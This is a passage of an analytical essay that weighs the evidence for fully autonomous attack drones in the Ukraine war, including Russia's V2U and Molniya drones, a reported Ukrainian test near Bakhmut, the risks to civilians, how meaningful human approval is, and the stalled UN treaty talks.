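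On 10 June 2026, Matthew Sparkes reported a more specific claim in New Scientist, concerning a test from about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode", with instructions to attack whatever they found. The drones sent back no video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones later inspected the area, and their operators concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

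If this is accurate, it meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon. But UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that such a system has killed soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also has something to gain. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule on human control, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026).

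The inspection is weak evidence too. Nobody watched the attack, and other weapons kill soldiers and burn trucks near Chasiv Yar, so the crews had to infer what caused the damage. Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, ten drones hit about three things. That fits poorly with his boast that "we know everything will be dead", and it may help explain why the test was reportedly a one-off. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took it as a sign that keeping people in the loop is more effective militarily.

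### Russia's V2U

In December 2024, Kirichenko wrote that the Russians "appear unconcerned about deploying autonomous systems" and were letting them carry out lethal operations independently. Eleven weeks later, he and Bendett wrote that Russia's military "at least for now" kept a human "firmly in the loop" for the decision to kill. This contradicts his earlier claim about what Russia was doing, but not his claim about its attitude.

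The evidence on Russian practice better supported the February version. The December article's example of a Russian AI drone, the Shturm 1.2, was a heavy quadcopter that Russia described as only semi-autonomous. The Tyuvik, an attack drone whose developers announced serial production in May 2025, also needed an operator to pick the target, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Kirichenko had no evidence in December that Russian drones were already killing on their own. He was right about Russia's attitude, though, and the situation described as holding "for now" changed within months.

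On 18 May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported a group of six Russian drones with wings painted in different colours. They reportedly navigated by recognising the terrain, selected their own targets and did not need an operator to approve the strike. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. Kirichenko described the same kind of group that September, writing that the drones "may be testing swarm coordination" and that each carried a 4G modem.

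A person could have used the modem to watch and intervene. The description fits the V2U, which CSIS has studied in more detail. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. These later drones had cameras and enough computing power to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

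This is reasonable evidence. Without a link, nobody could have approved a target after launch. The missing link alone wouldn't make the drone fully autonomous, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either, but the recognition software suggests that the drone was meant to choose its own target. CSIS also doesn't accept every claim about Russian AI. When ZALA Aero, another Russian manufacturer, reported successes for its Lancet drone against fast boats, Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like a human pilot's, and CSIS doubted that the final approach was autonomous.

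The most dramatic incident in CSIS's V2U study is less convincing. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a sign that the group chose its targets together. But the drones intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. CSIS acknowledges that it is inferring how the drones coordinate. It suggests that they recognise one another by their wing markings, but the markings could instead be there to help engineers tell the drones apart in test footage.

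In spring 2026, however, Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons didn't exist yet. Stepanenko told it that "the automatic decision-making component is still missing". Yet "Walrus", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said in the same article that both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely. Part of the disagreement is probably about reliability, since a drone that often picks the wrong target can still be fully autonomous. "Jack", another National Guard developer, said that systems which search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable at scale.

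### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 3 July 2026, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov said Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Viktor Kostenko's *Russia is using autonomous Molniya drones with artificial intelligence on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Three days later, a Molniya flying toward a petrol station in the city crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, as Andrew E. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times.

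Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) sets out the evidence that the drone was choosing its own target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside, with terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that they said showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack. They believe an operator sets the general destination, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks a target there, such as a propane tank.

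The drone's role was narrower than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also makes clear that a person had chosen the petrol station. The drone seems to have missed whatever it selected there. But no person made or could stop the final choice, so it still counts as full autonomy within that small area.

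All the technical findings come from Ukrainian officials and specialists, who have an interest in showing that Russia crossed this line. Journalists photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed Bubynets. The evidence is still much stronger than for the Chasiv Yar test, because investigators had physical drones and code to examine, and Beskrestnov gave his warning before anyone died.

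The type of drone also matters, because Russia already has the factories to make Molniyas in large numbers if it can add target selection at a reasonable cost. The Molniya began as a garage project made of foam and plywood and initially cost about $300. In the ordinary version, an operator marks the target and the software follows it without recognising what it is. CSIS says this kind of basic AI is now standard on every mass-produced model. It isn't clear how far Russia has got with target selection. The Strategist, citing Beskrestnov, reported in August that new Molniya variants were already in extensive use, but these had mesh radio links, which the drones without antennas lacked. "Autonomous" may therefore cover two versions, and only the one without antennas rules out a human operator.

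### The 2027 deadline

Zaluzhnyi predicted that by 2027 human involvement would be "fully or partially removed" both from controlling drones and from deciding whom to attack. Kirichenko based a deadline on this prediction in Euromaidan Press, giving Ukraine 18 months from September 2025 to outpace Russia. He wrote that whichever side mastered autonomous warfare first might gain a decisive advantage in the war.

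The prediction has held up fairly well, partly because "partially" is a low bar. The V2U probably met it in 2025, and the Zaporizhzhia drone in 2026. On a stronger reading, machines would choose targets as a normal part of the fighting, and that had not happened by late 2026. Meduza reported in August that both armies used machine vision at scale only for the last stage of an attack, after an operator had picked the target.

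UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stage, although the country has no wider policy on deploying autonomous weapons. When NPR watched the company The Fourth Law test a drone in October, the pilot selected a car and the software took over only after locking on to it. The company's test chief said that people always choose the target, though its founder, Azhnyuk, said that this kind of technology could also choose one autonomously.

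Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rule, Tom's Hardware reports. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said that Ukraine was testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reported no known deaths from those tests. The tests are hard to reconcile with a ban on fully autonomous operation unless the ministry exempts trials. Soldiers from the Khartiia brigade have described using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can pick out a target from a stored set and work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Stopping Development Is No Longer Possible* (2026). Their account doesn't show that the brigade lets the drone attack without approval.

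President Volodymyr Zelensky warned the United Nations in 2026 that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, the same date Zaluzhnyi gave. His wording implies that AI wasn't leading those decisions yet.

Kirichenko's 2027 deadline is harder to defend than his prediction. It assumes that being first matters enormously, and the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Russia appears to have fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in 2025. If Russia kept launching 30 to 50 of them a day, it would use 900 to 1,500 a month, compared with about 400 Lancets in September 2025. Yet Ukraine did more visible damage in its 2026 campaign against Russian supply roads, using drones whose targets people still chose. A more reliable autonomous drone could change that, but it would have to choose targets better than a pilot does, and there is no particular reason to expect either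 side to achieve that in 2027.

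## The risks he flags and the answers to them

### Mistaken targets

Kirichenko's most direct evidence that guidance software endangers civilians comes from Illia, a soldier in the 13th (Khartiia) Brigade. In the AI Frontiers essay, Illia calls automated guidance "awesome" but says he has seen cases where it "locks onto a target regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". He doesn't say how many cases he saw, or whether a drone hit anyone. The cause is also unclear. A pilot may have marked a civilian car and the software followed it. Or the software may have switched from a military truck to a car nearby, which would fit the tracking problems other pilots describe.

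Bondar told Nover that recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one, though people caught the error before anyone was killed. Every branch of the military she spoke to wanted a person to be able to stop a strike, because the software still produced too many false positives. They wanted this mainly for safety, and she said Ukraine "doesn't put ethical questions as the first priority".

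In the same essay, Kirichenko makes the much more serious claim that Ukraine has updated its "drone-training protocols" to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats, and that automated drones are therefore more likely to attack civilians, wounded soldiers and even friendly troops. He gives no source for this allegation, names no order, unit or official, and doesn't say whether he means the training of pilots or of software. The quotation that follows is Illia's opinion that Ukraine should "respond accordingly" when Russia violates the norms of war, which doesn't show that any protocol changed. The claim also fits poorly with the defence ministry's rule that people must verify targets, although units may not always follow it.

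Treston Wheat, chief geopolitical officer at the firm Insight Forward, disagrees. He told Kirichenko that AI "will absolutely reduce civilian casualties". In his example, a commander with several sources of intelligence misses a detail and orders a strike that harms civilians. Software that processes all of the information might catch it. Wheat gives no figures, and his example is about planning a strike, when there may be time for a second look. Illia was describing a drone already locked on to its target, a situation AI could make more dangerous even if it helps with planning.

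Israel's use of AI in Gaza is a better test of Wheat's argument, because it did involve planning. Kirichenko cites reports that an Israeli system called Lavender identified up to 37,000 people as possible Hamas operatives, which sped up air strikes that killed many civilians. Commanders can use such software to find reasons to call off a strike, but also to produce targets faster than anyone can check them, so its effect depends largely on how they use it.

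The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is sceptical too. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), it notes that promoters of new weapons often call them more humane, while the most technologically sophisticated current wars have brought civilians "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't show what effect AI has. To find out, somebody would have to compare civilian deaths in similar strikes with and without the software. Kirichenko writes in War Room that it remains to be seen which side is right, which is a fair summary of the evidence.

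### Unequal restraint and the "race to the bottom"

In 2023, Lexus, the National Guard pilot, was already asking what Ukraine would do if Russian soldiers dressed as civilians to avoid its drones. Bendett and Kirichenko turn this into a general problem in the Lieber Institute article. If one side trains its software to respect the law and the other ignores the law, the second side can exploit the first side's restraint. The incentive works like this:

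1. Ukraine's software spares whatever looks civilian, so looking civilian protects a Russian soldier. The more reliable the software is, the better the protection.
2. Russian troops switch to civilian cars and clothes, and some of them get through to Ukrainian positions.
3. A civilian car near the front is now more likely to contain soldiers. If one car in 20 does, a crew that attacks every car will be wrong 19 times out of 20. If half of them do, it will be wrong only half the time.
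4. Ukrainian crews, or the engineers who train the software, start treating doubtful cars as military.
5. The remaining civilians lose their protection. The disguise is now worth less to Russian soldiers too, but they have little reason to return to armoured vehicles, which drones also hunt.

Kirichenko's "race to the bottom" could happen this way even if Ukraine never wanted to attack civilians. The second step is well supported. Ihor, a pilot in the 23rd Mechanized Brigade, told him that Russians had attacked in Ukrainian uniforms, and the retired Australian general Mick Ryan wrote in April 2025 that Russian forces in towns often used scouts in civilian clothes. There is less support for the fourth step, because Kirichenko's only evidence that Ukraine has taken it is the unsourced claim about training protocols and Illia's opinion. Russian conduct also doesn't make this step lawful, since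 soldiers must still "do everything feasible" to avoid hitting civilians, as the Kyiv Independent puts it.

AI has caused little of this behaviour so far. A civilian car can fool a pilot watching a video as well as it can fool software. Bendett and Kirichenko link the use of civilian cars in assaults to a shortage of armoured vehicles. Kirichenko writes in AI Frontiers that Russia has sent wounded men back into combat, some on crutches, and has reportedly used some to draw Ukrainian fire. He attributes the practice to unit quotas, a lack of soldiers and attempts to hide casualties. He predicts that autonomous weapons will increase the pressure to use wounded men as decoys, but gives no example of this happening.

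The worst Russian conduct does not depend on AI. In Kherson, Russian pilots have hunted civilians with drones in what residents call a "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War compiled a dataset of confirmed FPV strikes on civilian targets and concluded that Russia had institutionalised the practice. Bendett and Kirichenko speculate that Russia may also be using such attacks to train AI models, but offer no evidence. Even software that perfectly distinguished civilians from soldiers would not prevent these attacks, because they are deliberate.

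AI could still make the problem worse. If thousands of drones carry the same model, a disguise that fools one may fool them all until somebody retrains the model, whereas one pilot may notice the rifle that another missed. Surrender is also harder to handle, because without a working link to the drone, a pilot can't break off an attack when a soldier raises his hands. The ICRC (2026) warned in an August working paper that autonomous weapons aimed at people endanger wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers, and could violate the ban on giving "no quarter", meaning leaving no survivors.

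### The spread to other wars

Kirichenko expects tactics and weapons refined in Ukraine to appear on other battlefields soon. His examples in AI Frontiers show that the technology and lessons are spreading. NATO has opened a joint training centre with Ukraine, and the German company Stark has built an attack drone with autonomous targeting. But some of his examples have little to do with eroding norms. Britain's StormShroud drone jams enemy radar, and Finland is training helicopter crews to shoot drones down.

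Attack drones have reached other wars. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that both sides in the US and Israeli war with Iran are using thousands of cheap, semi-autonomous ones. The Institute for the Study of War comes closer to Kirichenko's point about norms when it predicts that Russia's FPV tactics against civilians will become commonplace in future conflicts, whether or not Russia is fighting in them. That prediction mostly concerns a practice that human pilots developed, so if it is right, a rule covering only autonomous weapons would miss much of the harm that could spread from Ukraine's war.

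### Depending on software that can fail

In the April 2025 Lawfare article, Kirichenko warns that armies may come to depend on AI they don't understand. Even engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so commanders may not know when it will fail. Soldiers who always use the software may lose the skills to manage without it. Hackers could disable a system or, as he and Bendett add, turn drones against the people who launched them.

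Opponents can also defeat advanced technology with simple methods. Wheat points out that al-Qaeda responded to American electronic surveillance by using couriers and paper messages, and that Hezbollah hid missile launch sites under fire-suppression blankets in its 2006 war with Israel. Neither example involves an autonomous weapon, but both count against the claim, made by a Russian blogger Kirichenko quotes, that AI will make camouflage impossible. Russia has also repainted aircraft to try to confuse image-recognition software.

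The loss of skills is the most plausible of these dangers for Ukraine. Autonomous features appeal to a country short of pilots in large part because soldiers can learn to use them quickly. But a soldier with only a day's training can't fly the last stretch by hand when the software confuses a truck with the trees behind it. Most Ukrainian drone pilots still fly manually, so the skill has not yet been lost. The risk will grow as guidance improves, since an army is more likely to stop teaching manual flying once the software usually works.

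Kirichenko lists a jammed signal among the failures that could leave a high-tech army helpless, but onboard guidance exists largely to keep a drone useful when its signal is jammed. Flying without a radio link also removes one way for a hacker to take over a drone in flight. An attacker could still tamper with the software before launch, and nobody could correct the result without a link. An army that uses autonomous drones therefore relies less on communications and more on getting the software right before launch.

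### Legitimacy

Paul Lushenko, an assistant professor at the US Army War College, told Kirichenko in 2024 that Ukraine had "better slow down to train these models" to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Otherwise it might lose international legitimacy, and with it US willingness to keep supplying weapons. Kirichenko concludes in the same article that "Ukraine has little choice but to press forward".

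These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they may concern different kinds of software. A drone with terminal guidance relies on its pilot to tell a military truck from a civilian one, so Ukraine can keep improving guidance without first solving the problem Lushenko describes. It must solve that problem before letting software choose targets. Going slowly on target selection has done Ukraine little harm so far, since people chose the targets in its successful 2026 campaign against Russian supply roads. Lushenko's advice is therefore sound if it applies to target selection, and Kirichenko's conclusion is reasonable if it covers only guidance.

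The United States is also unlikely to punish Ukraine merely for using autonomous weapons. Campaigners say American diplomats worked to weaken proposed rules on them at the 2026 UN talks. Footage of a Ukrainian drone killing a family in a car would be more dangerous for Kyiv, whether a pilot or software had chosen the car. Lushenko compares Ukraine with Israel, whose reputation he says suffered because its AI targeting killed so many civilians, but he doesn't say that Israel lost American weapons as a result.

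### Whether human approval means anything

The soldiers Kirichenko quotes on this subject want a person to choose the target. Danylo, a pilot in the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade with the call sign "Kasper", accepts AI guidance only after a human has identified the threat. Vasyl, the reconnaissance commander from the 128th Brigade, goes further and would limit AI to guiding munitions to coordinates set in advance. The AI Frontiers and War Room articles quote the same two men, so they show that some experienced soldiers hold this view but not that most do. Vasyl's limit might not protect civilians better, because a munition sent to fixed coordinates will strike that spot even if a bus has stopped there since launch.

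Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, thinks that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion. He told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He argues that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and is right, but that an operator who disagrees and is right ultimately changes nothing. That last step is wrong, at least for a single strike, because an operator who correctly rejects a target saves whoever was there.

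The pressure he describes is real, though, and it grows with the number of targets. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, the system that marks possible targets in Ukrainian drone footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. The work is spread across many people, and nobody has published how many targets each person checks. But a tired analyst with a long queue could easily start approving whatever the software suggests, and the approval would mean little even though it followed the rule.

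Human control can be real in one part of the war even if it is nominal in another. Hoskins's criticism applies much less to an FPV pilot who finds a truck in the video and clicks on it, because the software hasn't made a recommendation for the pilot to defer to. Bondar's account of the misclassified Ukrainian soldier also shows that people sometimes catch the machine's errors.

The Cipher Brief proposes a way to find out whether operators are really checking the software's recommendations. Armies would record how often operators overrule the software, and treat approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning. They would also limit the number of urgent alerts each person receives. A high approval rate could also mean that the software is good, so auditors would need to insert known errors and see whether operators caught them.

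Requiring human approval can itself lead to deaths, because waiting for it during a mass attack could let drones through to a city. The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. A person supervises and can intervene ("human on the loop"). The case for this arrangement is strong when the target is an unmanned aircraft and there are only seconds to act, but much weaker for a drone hunting people or vehicles on a road. The Octopus also seems to conflict with the ministry's verification rule, so either the ministry makes exceptions or crews don't use the interceptor to its full capability.

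Kirichenko's view of human control is unclear. In War Room he writes that humans will "remain in control of battlefield decisions", but ends by warning that the world risks granting machines the power to decide who lives and dies, after which "there is no going back". Both statements could be true if the first is a prediction about the near future and the second a warning about what might follow. But he supports the first mainly by noting that people will still have to repair and redeploy the machines, which doesn't give them control over whom the machines kill. He doesn't argue for his claim that the change would be irreversible, though Ryan, in the Lieber Institute article, expects autonomous targeting to escape regulation as social media did.

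### Treaties and self-imposed limits

Bendett and Kirichenko wrote in February 2025 that a complete ban on fully autonomous drones was highly unlikely. They quote Lushenko's view that states expect these weapons to give them an edge in future wars. They add that many systems run on cheap commercial computers that governments can hardly restrict. Their "next best solution" is for states to adopt their own limits, informed by evolving international norms. Three months later, Kirichenko warned in AI Frontiers that without "regulatory intervention" norms would keep eroding and battlefield necessity alone would determine how armies used autonomous systems.

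National rules are a form of regulation too, so he hasn't quite contradicted himself. But his own argument about unequal restraint applies to them, since he and Bendett say an enemy without such limits can exploit a state that has them. Self-imposed limits will probably last only where they put a state at little disadvantage in combat. Ukraine's rule on verifying targets has survived partly because the software isn't yet good enough to make people want to drop the rule, and officials were already discussing in 2026 how to loosen it.

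A treaty wouldn't solve this if Russia refused to join or broke its word. Ukraine may have had that in mind on 2 December 2024, when the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations. Ukraine abstained, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. These countries all have reason to fear Russia and may not want limits that Russia would ignore. The resolution was not binding, but it created a new forum for discussion, which Human Rights Watch (2024) took as a reason to start negotiating a treaty.

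In an advocacy paper, the ICRC proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. These rules would mostly not cover terminal guidance on to a truck that a pilot had marked, because a person selected the target. The Octopus could remain legal with restrictions. The reported 2024 test near Bakhmut, in which drones were to attack whatever they found, would be prohibited. So would Russia's V2U, if it uses its ability to recognise people to attack them. Because the rules would govern what a weapon does, the easy availability of its parts is more a problem for enforcement than an argument against having rules.

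Campaigners for a treaty say it is easier to stop a weapon before armies depend on it. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed to before the weapons were widely used. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because autonomous weapons are already in use and are far more useful to armies than blinding lasers. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously.

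Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of opening negotiations in September, including 70 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place. A group of government experts had just finished three years of work with a report affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version dropped its references to predictability, reliability and explainability, the qualities Kirichenko worries that AI models lack.

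The convention's parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia objected on the final night to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by 3:30 in the morning. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches the news coverage. On 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see it less favourably.

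The result supports Bendett and Kirichenko's prediction, and the reason was roughly the one they gave. A treaty is still possible, but Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Such a treaty could discourage companies in member states from building the worst systems and make it harder for other armies to buy them, though it would do little to restrain Russia in Ukraine.
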